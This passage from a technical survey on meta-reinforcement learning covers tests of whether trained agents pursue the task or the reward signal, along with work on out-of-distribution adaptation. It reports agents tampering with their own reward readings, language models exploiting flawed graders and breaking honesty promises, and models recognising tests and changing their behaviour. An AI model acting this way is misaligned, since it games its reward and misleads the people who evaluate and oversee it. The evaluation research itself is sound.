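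For task inference, the most important assumption is that the agent sees the level. The main results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues depend on it. When the level is hidden, no policy may be able to do the best thing everywhere, and the lowest worst-case regret is above zero. They extend Theorem 2 to this case by adding a term g to the tolerance, so the agent's return in deployment is within ε + g of the best available:

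g = (lowest possible worst-case regret) − (lowest possible regret on the deployment mix)

In the two-lever example, g is large. On an even mix of tasks, an agent that doesn't know the task earns at most about 7.21 over ten pulls, 0.79 less than an agent that does. By symmetry, the even mix is the adversary's best choice, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.79. If every machine in deployment is task A, an agent that always pulls left loses nothing, so g = 0.79. The theorem guarantees only that the trained agent comes within 0.79 + ε of that agent's result.

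The agent could use part of this allowance to pursue a proxy. The problem gets worse if some levels are much harder to identify than others, because high unavoidable regret on those levels removes the incentive to improve on the easier ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective could fix this by continuing to reduce regret on the remaining levels once the worst case can't improve.

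The method's other main assumption is that the reward signal is reliable on the distinguishing levels. Whether the method can separate the channel-seeker from the task-server depends on this assumption. Suppose some levels include the button that puts 1 on the reward channel without a payout. If the outer loop calculates return from that same channel, pressing the button counts as perfect play with zero regret. The adversary would even choose levels that penalise the task-server for leaving the button alone. To favour the task-server, the designer needs a separate record of payouts that the button can't change.

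## Testing which goal the trained agent pursues

Goals that earn the same return in training can require different actions in other situations, so an evaluator can create such situations to test which goal an agent pursues. The hard part is creating situations that the agent can interpret correctly. Otherwise, a surprising choice may come from misinterpreting the situation rather than from an unexpected goal.

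### Altering the reward signal

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a test for agents that receive their reward as an input:

1. Train an agent with a memory, and include the reward from the previous step in its observations.
2. At test time, alter the reward that the agent observes.
3. Measure how far the agent keeps pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one.
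4. Run the same test on an agent that has no reward input, and on one that sees beforehand what reward each action would bring.

Hubinger wanted to know whether training stores a goal in the agent's weights or teaches the agent to find its goal in the environment. If the reward is altered, an agent with a stored goal should still score well on the original reward, or score badly on both. An agent that finds its goal in the environment should score well on the altered reward and badly on the original.

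The test is most informative for agents trained on a single reward function. A meta-RL agent can't store the current task in its weights, because the task changes from one lifetime to the next. We should therefore expect the agent to follow an altered signal, and the open question is why.

Inverting the reward signal doesn't show which goal the agent pursues. Suppose the two-lever machine is set to task A, where the left lever pays out 80% of the time and the right lever 20%. At test time, the reward channel gives 1 for each failure and 0 for each payout. The left lever now produces a 1 on 20% of pulls and the right lever on 80%, exactly as an uninverted channel would in task B. Both agents therefore come to pull right, the channel-seeker because that lever gives higher readings and the task-server because the readings are evidence for task B. Over ten pulls, each agent receives readings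 that total about 7.21 on average and collects only 2.79 payouts.

### Two ways to separate the number from the task

A second source of evidence can separate these two agents. Suppose a sign on the machine always shows the true task, and the agent knows that 10% of machines have an inverted channel. The sign shows task A, so both agents start on the left. Each reading of 0 from that lever multiplies the odds of an inverted channel by 4, so two zeros in a row raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9. The channel-seeker now expects higher numbers on the right and switches. The task-server stays on the left because it knows from the sign that the true task rewards the left lever.

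The test works only if the agent has already learned about faulty channels, but teaching it about them can spoil the test. If the outer loop trains on faulty machines, it selects for agents that stay on the left when it counts true payouts and for agents that switch when it counts readings. Either way, the test only confirms what training selected. Training the network on faults only by having it forecast readings while another program pulls the levers could avoid this. The network would then learn what a faulty channel looks like without being rewarded for a particular response.

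The evaluator can also give the agent a chance to alter the reading. This test requires the button that puts 1 on the reward channel and a tray that catches a coin at every real payout. The evaluator first presses the button a few times, so the agent's history contains several readings of 1 with an empty tray. If the channel-seeker then presses the button ten times, it gets a total of 10, more than it can expect from the levers. Without the tray, a task-server could reasonably mistake the button for a third lever that always pays.

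The evaluator can control for agents that don't know how to use the button by connecting it to a real payout. An agent that presses the button when doing so drops a coin, but not when it only changes the number, is acting like a task-server.

### Modelling a reward channel that the agent can influence

Standard simulators can't run the button test, because they deliver the reward directly to the agent and nothing inside the simulation can change it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a platform without this guarantee. They separate the true reward, which serves only to evaluate the agent, from the feedback that the agent learns from:

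true reward = r(Sₜ, Aₜ)
feedback sent: Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)
feedback received: D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁)

S is the state, A is the action and K is a query from the agent, which for ordinary rewards is the action it took. The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ. The corruption function c describes how the environment changes the feedback before it reaches the agent. In the button example, c outputs 1 if the agent has just pressed the button and leaves D unchanged otherwise.

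In the REALab simulator, c comes from ordinary physics. The agent moves around a three-dimensional room, where the distance between two blocks along one axis represents its current reward. The agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Moving one block makes the reading wrong until the next update, while moving the other, which serves as the reference point, also makes every later reading wrong.

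Kumar and colleagues describe three agents in a room where the true reward came from collecting apples. An agent trained on the reward reading went straight to the blocks, carried them away and ignored the apples. An agent trained to copy demonstrated actions, which also arrived through blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third agent received advice on how valuable each action was and chose the action rated highest at each step. It collected apples until it happened to come near the blocks, then picked up the blocks.

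These are descriptions of typical behaviour, without rates. The agents learned from the same readings they could distort, so in the first and third cases moving the blocks increased the quantity that training maximised. The experiment therefore compares what different kinds of feedback select for. To test an inner objective, a designer could fix the blocks to the floor during training, then freeze the weights and release the blocks.

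Moving a block doesn't prove intent, because an agent may knock into one while exploring. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness. They recommend measuring the true return and the gap between the value written to the blocks and the value read from them, then comparing both measurements with a baseline agent's.

### False rewards for an agent that learns in context

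A short search found no published run of Hubinger's test on a recurrent agent trained on return, and none that added a second source of evidence or a way to alter the reading. The nearest experiment is in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which uses a transformer trained to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. At test time, an attacker falsifies some of the rewards the transformer sees while its weights stay fixed.

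The tasks were bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. On 40% of pulls, an attacker added a fixed amount to the reward. The amount differed by arm, and the attacker had learned which amounts would do the most harm. A second version of the transformer trained against such attackers, with the arm that was actually best as the correct answer. The table shows regret measured in true rewards, where lower is better. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

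| Rewards the agent sees | Ordinary transformer | Trained against attackers | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 11.5 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Falsified to mislead the ordinary transformer | 59.4 | 24.8 | 97.7 |
| Falsified by random amounts | 37.2 | 38.7 | 34.2 |

The ordinary transformer lost about five times as much under attack, so its choices depend on the observed rewards. As with the inverted channel, this fits both an agent that values those rewards in themselves and one that trusts them as evidence. The version trained against attackers better distinguishes the two. It had learned to use the observed rewards as evidence that might be false, because an agent that only sought high observed rewards would have chosen whatever the attacker made look best.

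However, this version seems to have learned the habits of particular attackers rather than a general caution about the channel. Random falsification hurt it as much as it hurt the ordinary version. In a separate comparison, its regret rose to 88.1 against an attacker that adapted to its behaviour, while a version trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1.

Sasnauskas and colleagues could train this behaviour only because they had correct answers from outside the reward channel. Their results show that a designer with such answers can train an agent that doesn't simply trust the rewards it observes. The results don't show which goal an agent acquires when return is its only training signal.

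### CoinRun and the mazes

Researchers have tested visible proxies much more directly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on games in which a feature always accompanied the reward, then tested them with the two separated. The agents had no memory and no reward input, so the tests concern proxy-seekers and can't identify a channel-seeker.

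In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When it was placed at random during testing, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to do this.

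How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the coin, since the coin often lies on its route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come from dodging obstacles better. In one level, it repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

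The same paper presents a proprietary method from the authors' company that forms two hypotheses about the reward, here "reach the coin" and "reach the right". A person then picks one, and the agent trains on it in the new levels. This raised the success rate to 71.70%, a clear improvement but well short of the solution the paper claims.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it was not aiming for the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence did not noticeably change them. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

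They also trained agents in mazes:

- In one maze game, a mouse always found cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere within a small region around the corner during training didn't cure this, and the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large.
- In another, the reward was a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.
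- In a third, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

The yellow gem example shows a limit of such tests. Each object shares one feature with the training goal, and nothing in training made colour a less valid goal than shape. The agent's choice shows which feature it prefers, but whether that choice is a failure depends on what the designer intended.

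An agent can also do badly because it has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by testing whether the agent's path is better explained as an attempt to maximise some reward function, averaged over a list of candidates, or as the output of a fixed rule with no goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the true reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals and rules the evaluator lists as candidates.

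### Comparing training methods

The same kind of test can compare outer loops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small mazes and varied how many training levels were distinguishing, meaning that the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. They then tested every agent only on distinguishing levels. Like the CoinRun agents, these agents had no memory.

The baseline was domain randomisation, which draws training levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average return. Two other methods, PLR and ACCEL, approximate minimax regret. PLR stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that give high regret.

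| Maze | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so no share is safe in every environment. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation failed. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it each level's exact best return, which a separate program calculated. It then resisted the proxy in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

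Designers rarely know the exact best return on a level, so in practice they estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved there minus its current average. This estimate failed in the keys-and-chests maze, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. If the agent has never done well on a level, its highest return underestimates the best possible one, so the estimated regret is too low and the method neglects the level. With a hidden task, the estimate could also be too high, because the highest return may come from a lucky guess.

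Most of the ACCEL experiments used edits that couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL was able to avoid the proxy even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

If a network stores its goal somewhere, a researcher might be able to find and replace it. One attempt used a transformer agent with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game that rewards achievements such as gathering materials and making tools.

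The first approach was to train linear probes, simple decoders that predict from the network's activity which goal the agent is pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw game screen in symbolic form. What the agent should do next is usually obvious from its surroundings and inventory, so accurate decoding wasn't evidence that the network stored a goal. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes found didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

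The second approach worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on narrow rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on that copy's reward.

This shows that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the changed weights held its goal beforehand, since their new values came from a network trained to behave in the new way. Each reward also needed its own set of weights. If the agent had stored a single goal, the researcher could have changed only that. The findings fit a collection of reflexes, each tied to its own outcome, better than a single goal. Mini and others reported in 2023 that they could change a maze-solving agent's behaviour by editing an internal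 feature related to its goal, so agents may differ in this respect.

In a meta-RL agent, the researcher would also have to separate the agent's goal from its belief about the task. Planting the belief that the current task is B should make both a channel-seeker and a task-server switch levers. Editing the goal should leave the agent's belief unchanged but change how the agent acts on it, for example whether it presses the button. Nobody seems to have shown this in a recurrent agent.

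### Does an outer loop make agents act for later episodes?

A goal also has a time horizon. Standard meta-RL isn't meant to reward sacrifices whose benefits come only after the agent's lifetime ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether adding an outer loop can extend an agent's horizon without changing its stated objective.

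Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The inner training used a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward mattered and the training should have produced an agent that defects.

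Without an outer loop, the agent didn't learn to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated a step earlier were doing well, so the outer loop kept them. Replacing population-based training with a policy gradient over several steps had the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm. Agents trained with an outer loop also failed a second test, in which a deliberately bad prediction made later predictions easier.

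Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. In three of five runs without one, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. It therefore credited the current action with a reward that the previous action had earned.

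Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, in which the agents rotate through several copies of the environment. A cooperating agent then benefits whichever agent arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage in the selection. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

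Unlike the outer loop in *RL²*, this one tuned learners on a single task and copied their weights, and its agents had no memory. The risk carries over if part of the world persists from one lifetime to the next and the outer loop compares agents that have lived in different versions of it. Resetting the world for every lifetime prevents the risk from arising in this way.

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger had suggested a similar test, in which an agent can do something that raises its reward only in the next episode. A commenter objected that such behaviour need not come from a misaligned inner objective. For example, a training scheme might randomise the weights of any agent that fails an episode and leave the others unchanged. If run for long enough, it will end up with agents that make future success more likely, because those agents survive. Hubinger accepted that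 this could count as a problem with the outer objective, but thought it an important safety concern either way.

### Do language models serve the task or the signal?

Language models that improve over repeated attempts may respond mainly to which earlier attempts they are shown, and only weakly to the rewards those attempts received. Kwon and colleagues measured how often a model repeated its earlier programs for a coding problem. With no record of these in its context, 16.3% of its answers matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it the attempts without their rewards raised this to 34.3%. Adding rewards made it repeat its best attempt more often and its worst less often, but this effect was at most 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt at all. Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the repetition rate only from 30.5% to about 27%.

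The order of the attempts in the context mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end raised the rate at which the models repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. These models mostly imitate what they have just read, a possibility distinct from both the channel-seeker and the task-server. Kwon and colleagues didn't test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, which may behave differently.

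A model that reflects on its score can respond more strongly. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), the model sees its reward, considers how to do better and tries again in the same context. The tasks require steadily more skill and more willingness to deceive for extra reward, and the last one lets the model tamper with its own reward. The paper concludes that this procedure can lead honest models to exploit flaws in the scoring. This behaviour is worrying, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the inverted channel, since a model could take a high score as evidence that the user wants the shortcut.

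Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, remove much of this ambiguity by giving the model separate beliefs about what its developers want and what the grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. Both copies then face the same choice, and the difference in their behaviour measures how much it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

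This method also deals with the problem of teaching an agent about a faulty channel, because the model learns about the grader from text and gets no reward for acting on what it learns. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, the newer model gpt-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

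Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

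The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless style choices, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to exploit flawed tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pursuing the reward signal instead of the task. It comes from models without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The belief about the grader was also stored in the weights, so the method doesn't measure how a model responds to rewards that arrive during a lifetime. It also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

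### What a combination of tests could establish

A single result nearly always has an innocent explanation, usually that the agent didn't understand the change. Pairing each test with a control in which the agent needs the same understanding makes that explanation less plausible. On the two-lever machine, the pairs could look like this:

| Test | Control | What a task-server should do |
|---|---|---|
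| The sign is right and the channel is inverted | The sign is right and the channel is honest | Stay on the better lever in both |
| The button changes only the reading | The button also drops a coin | Press only when a coin drops |
| The light flashes on failures | The machine has no light | Collect about as many payouts in both |
| A message says that task A is 99% likely | The machine has no message and the prior is even | Require much more evidence to leave the left lever after the message |

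If an agent behaved this way throughout, it would be hard to explain its behavior as seeking a channel, following the light as a proxy, or keeping a simple tally. An evaluator could predict its choices on similar machines by assuming that its goal is to do the task. The prediction would hold whether the agent represents that goal explicitly or has a set of rules that produce the same choices.

The number of trials limits how strong the conclusion can be. If an agent faces the button on 50 independent machines and never presses it, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would press on fewer than about 6% of such machines. This result gives little evidence about how the agent would respond to a rare trigger that none of the 50 contained. The evaluator should also repeat the tests on several training runs, because the same procedure produced some Q-learning agents that learned to cooperate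 in the prisoner's dilemma and others that learned to defect.

An evaluator can't use behaviour alone to detect an agent that recognises the tests and adjusts its behaviour to suit them. The evaluator would need evidence from inside the network, such as a single edit that leaves the agent's beliefs intact but changes its choices in all four tests to those expected under a new goal. No such edit was found in the Craftax agent, and one may not exist in an agent made of separate reflexes.

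## Testing adaptation to tasks outside the training distribution

Testing what goal an agent has involves putting it in unfamiliar situations. The agent may also fail to adapt to these situations, whatever its goal, because training has shaped how it searches for evidence and what it infers from that evidence.

The usual evaluation, as Hoppmann and Scholz set it out, keeps some tasks out of training and later measures how well the agent adapts to them, but both sets of tasks come from the same distribution. For example, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained a transformer on suboptimal data and found that it matched Thompson sampling on bandits it had not seen in training. This result shows that it had not just memorised individual bandits, but is weak evidence of how well the transformer would do on bandits whose payouts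 follow a different pattern.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar task

A test task can differ from the training tasks in several ways:

- *The same tasks in other proportions.* Most goals in the circle were in the north during training, and most are now in the south.
- *Values between or beyond those in training.* Training used goals one and two units from the centre, and the test puts them at one and a half units or at three.
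- *New combinations of known parts.* The agent has fetched keys and it has avoided guards, but never both in one task.
- *New kinds of reward.* Every training task rewarded reaching a place, and the test rewards staying away from one.

If only the proportions of tasks change between training and testing, an ideal Bayesian agent can still reach the right belief, because its prior gave every test task some probability. The prior gave no probability to a goal beyond the trained range, so the agent's behaviour there depends on how its network generalises. A new kind of reward may also require skills that the agent never practised. Kuo and colleagues' test with more accurate listening was a mild change of value.

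Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that agents typically fail to transfer even to settings slightly different from training. He separates conditions the environment imposes, such as gravity, from conditions the agent's behaviour influences, such as its battery level. This matters for testing because one shift can cause another. If an evaluator changes only the goal, but a robot must search further to find it, the robot also drains its battery more and ends up in states it rarely met in training.

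### What a wrong prior costs

The two levers show the cost of changed proportions exactly. If p is the share of training tasks that were task A, the Bayes-optimal agent starts on the left lever with odds of p/(1 − p) on A. Each failure divides those odds by 4, so the agent switches after n straight failures, where n is the smallest whole number for which

4ⁿ > p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, and two failures are enough to make the agent switch. With p = 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1, and it takes five. Each additional 9 in p adds about 1.7 failures. If p = 1, the odds are infinite and the agent never switches, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

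The table gives the average reward over ten pulls for agents that are Bayes-optimal for different training mixes:

| Share of task A in training | Straight failures needed to switch | Reward if the task is A | Reward if the task is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.21 | 7.21 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 7.93 | 5.79 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 8.00 | 3.44 |
| 1 | Never | 8.00 | 2.00 |

A strong prior toward one task makes the agent slightly better at that task but much worse at the other. Compared with the agent trained on an even mix of tasks A and B, the agent trained with task A at probability 0.999 earns 0.79 more reward in task A and 3.77 less in task B. When half the test tasks are B, it averages 5.72, compared with 7.21 for the agent trained on the even mix and 6.86 for the agent trained with task A at probability 0.9.

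During training, a network trained only on task A occasionally encountered five failures in a row on the left arm, and pulling left again was still correct every time. Training therefore never taught it to switch after repeated failures. The network doesn't literally store a zero probability for other tasks, so it might still switch after twenty failures, but only because of how it happened to generalise.

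### What theory guarantees

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on this cost for some Bayesian algorithms. Suppose that nature draws tasks from one prior and the algorithm assumes another. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. Then the wrong prior changes expected total reward by at most

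2 · n · H² · ε · B

Here H is the number of pulls, and B is an upper bound on the gap between the best and worst arms' average rewards. The number n limits how sensitive the algorithm is to its belief. When the belief changes by some total variation distance, the action probabilities change by at most n times that distance. Thompson sampling has n = 1. The theorem requires rewards to be bounded in this way, but a related result covers rewards with thin tails, and a version of the theorem applies to general problems with hidden states.

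H appears squared because the wrong prior can change any of the H decisions, each with an average probability of at most 2nε, and one changed decision can alter everything that follows, reducing the reward by up to B on every pull.

For ten pulls of the two levers, B is 0.6. If the true mix is even and Thompson sampling uses a prior of 51% on task A, then ε is 0.01 and the bound is 1.2. With a prior of 90%, ε is 0.4 and the bound is 48, which is useless because no two policies can differ by more than 6. In general, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H).

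Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the squared H is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, which resembles the oracle bandit, one arm has a small probability ε of being the best. Otherwise it gives little reward but reveals which other arm is best. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling pulls this arm about once every 1/ε pulls, because it might be the best, and the pull reveals which arm is. With a prior that rules out this possibility, it never pulls the arm. The loss is about εH²/2, or nearly 5 out of a possible 100 when H is 100 and ε is 0.001. The example needs a contrived prior and far more arms than pulls, so typical losses should be smaller.

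The theorem doesn't cover the Bayes-optimal agent on the two levers, because its action changes completely when its belief in task A moves from 0.501 to 0.499, so no finite n works. A short argument gives a different bound for such agents. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can earn on any task. Replacing one prior with the other changes a fixed policy's average return by at most εR. The agent's policy is the best one for the training prior, so under the true prior it falls short of the best by at most 2εR. For the agent trained at 0.9 and tested on an even mix, the bound is 4.8, while the actual loss is 0.35. But the argument applies only to a policy that is exactly optimal for the training prior, which the outer loop rarely produces.

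Neither bound helps with goals beyond the trained range. If the training and test tasks don't overlap, ε is 1 and the bounds permit almost any loss.

When the test distribution is fixed, the agent can learn a better prior from it. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on six-armed bandits with ten pulls per lifetime, in which some arms tended to be good or bad together. After exploring for 5,000 lifetimes to estimate the average payouts and these correlations, Thompson sampling did nearly as well as it did with the true prior. A version that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward. Under their guarantees, halving the error in the prior takes four times as many lifetimes.

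### Searching where the training goals were

An agent can fail on a goal outside the trained range before it receives any evidence of where the goal is. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple model in which the agent goes to one place per episode, chosen at random from a fixed search distribution d, until it finds the goal. If the goal is g, the search takes 1/d(g) episodes on average, so the agent never finds a goal that has zero probability under d.

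For example, suppose there are 10 places near the start and 90 far away. The search distribution with the shortest average search visits each place in proportion to the square root of its probability as a goal:

| Share of far goals in training | Episodes to find a near goal | Episodes to find a far goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Never finds it |
| 1% | 13 | 388 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 |

When far goals make up 1% of the training goals, the agent can find far goals it otherwise could not, though slowly, and its search for near goals is little affected. Preparing fully for far goals makes near goals take four times as long to find, so a designer can't simply train for the widest possible range.

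Ajay and colleagues avoid choosing a single range. Their method, DiAMetR, trains several recurrent agents, each for a different degree of shift. For each agent, an adversary chooses the task distribution q that hurts it most, within a limit δ on how far q may be from the training distribution:

minimise over policies the maximum over q of E_q[ regret ], subject to D(p ‖ q) ≤ δ

where D is the KL divergence. With δ = 0 this is ordinary meta-RL. For changed proportions, the adversary gives new weights to the existing training tasks. For values beyond the training range, it uses a learned model that generates reward functions from a list of numbers z, and moves the distribution of z.

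The practical algorithm differs from this definition only in that its adversary lowers return instead of raising regret. The two objectives are equivalent only if the best possible return is the same on every task, but even an optimal agent normally gets less return when the goal is farther away.

At test time, a Thompson sampler treats the trained agents as the arms of a bandit. It repeatedly picks an agent, runs it for a whole lifetime, and records the return, gradually settling on the agent that does best. This assumes that the test distribution, though unknown, stays fixed.

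In the main experiment, a four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal that gave a reward of 1. The training goals were up to 0.5 units from the start, in any direction. The test goals lay in four bands beyond that, the furthest between 0.65 and 0.7. In a second version, the training distances followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2, so a few training goals, less than 1%, fell in the furthest band. The researchers also tested a robot gripper searching for an object, an arm pushing a block, and a simple robot in changing winds.

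DiAMetR matched or beat *RL²*, VariBAD and HyperX on both the training tasks and the shifted ones. Its performance fell as the goals moved outwards, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead grew with the size of the shift. Choosing among its agents at test time worked better than always using the most cautious one or a moderately cautious one.

For these results, the sampler had 250 lifetimes of test experience to choose an agent, or 100,000 steps for the four-legged robot. To make the comparison fair, Ajay and colleagues trained the other methods' weights further on the same number of lifetimes. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well any of the agents adapts to a single shifted task without this preparation.

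DiAMetR also depended on a designer's knowledge of the reward. Its generating model was built on the assumption that reward peaks at one location and falls off with distance, which let it produce goals further out. When the researchers replaced it with a standard model without this structure, performance on the shifted tasks fell. The method extends a known kind of reward to new values, so it could not be expected to produce a reward for staying away from a place.

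### Keeping a general method in reserve

An agent can also adapt to unfamiliar tasks with a learning method that doesn't depend on the training distribution. Gradient-based agents such as MAML, for example, keep updating their weights on the new task. Bhatia and colleagues describe such methods as typically better than recurrent ones on out-of-distribution tasks, but slower to adapt. The advantage holds only if the agent encounters some reward, because an agent that never reaches a distant goal has nothing to learn from with either method.

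*RL³* includes a general method by taking action-value estimates as extra inputs. These estimates eventually become accurate even for tasks that had zero probability under the training distribution. Bhatia and colleagues compared *RL³* with a transformer version of *RL²* on three kinds of shift.

In the five-armed bandit test, the arms' success probabilities came from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Over 500 pulls, *RL³* earned 434.9 and *RL²* earned 430.2, each with a standard error of 2.8, so the difference could be noise. Both agents earned more than the roughly 393 they earned on the training distribution, because the new distribution contains more arms that nearly always give a reward. Raw scores on different distributions therefore can't show whether an agent adapted better or worse.

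For random problems with ten states, the shift made each action's outcome more predictable. *RL³* was slightly ahead in lifetimes of up to 500 steps and clearly ahead in longer ones. But the same gap appeared on the training distribution. Much of the gap therefore reflects an advantage in long lifetimes rather than a special ability to handle shift.

The 13 × 13 grid gave the most informative results. The agent had to reach a goal past obstacles and slippery, penalised or fatal tiles, and Bhatia and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

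| Change to the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions always work as intended, except on wet tiles | Both agents improved, and *RL³* gained 80% more points than *RL²* |
| More wet tiles, on which the agent always slips | Both lost about the same number of points |
| Denser obstacles, or more fatal tiles | *RL³* stayed well ahead |
| Goals only in the corners | *RL³* stayed well ahead, and the version that groups neighbouring tiles did even better |

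The pattern fits the explanation that *RL³* benefits from accurate value estimates, which it gets sooner when actions have predictable results. Only the corner test changed the reward function alone, and it probably changed how often familiar goals appeared more than it introduced new ones. Each score is based on 1,000 test tasks but is the median of only three training runs, so the variation between runs is unclear.

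### When the evidence is unfamiliar but the task is not

Agents that learn from stored data face a further problem because the data come from other policies, but at test time they have to infer the task from their own behaviour.

Suppose the stored data for the two levers come from experts who pull the better lever 95% of the time. A pull of the left lever is then strong evidence for task A, whatever the result. A failed pull on the left has a probability of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 in the task A data and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 in the task B data, so a network trained to identify the task would give odds of nearly 5 to 1 on A. When the agent itself pulls left and fails, the correct odds are 4 to 1 on B, even though the tasks and their proportions haven't changed.

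Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, design their method, MetaSTAR, to avoid this error. They split each step into what the data collector influences, the state and action X_b, and what the task determines, the reward and next state X_t. The information that a task description Z holds about the data then has two parts:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

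where I measures shared information. In the lever example, the left-hand part of the sum is what Z captures about which lever pays, and the other part is what it captures about which lever the experts liked. MetaSTAR tries to keep the former and suppress the latter by training a transformer to predict what each action leads to. An additional loss pulls together the descriptions of data from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks.

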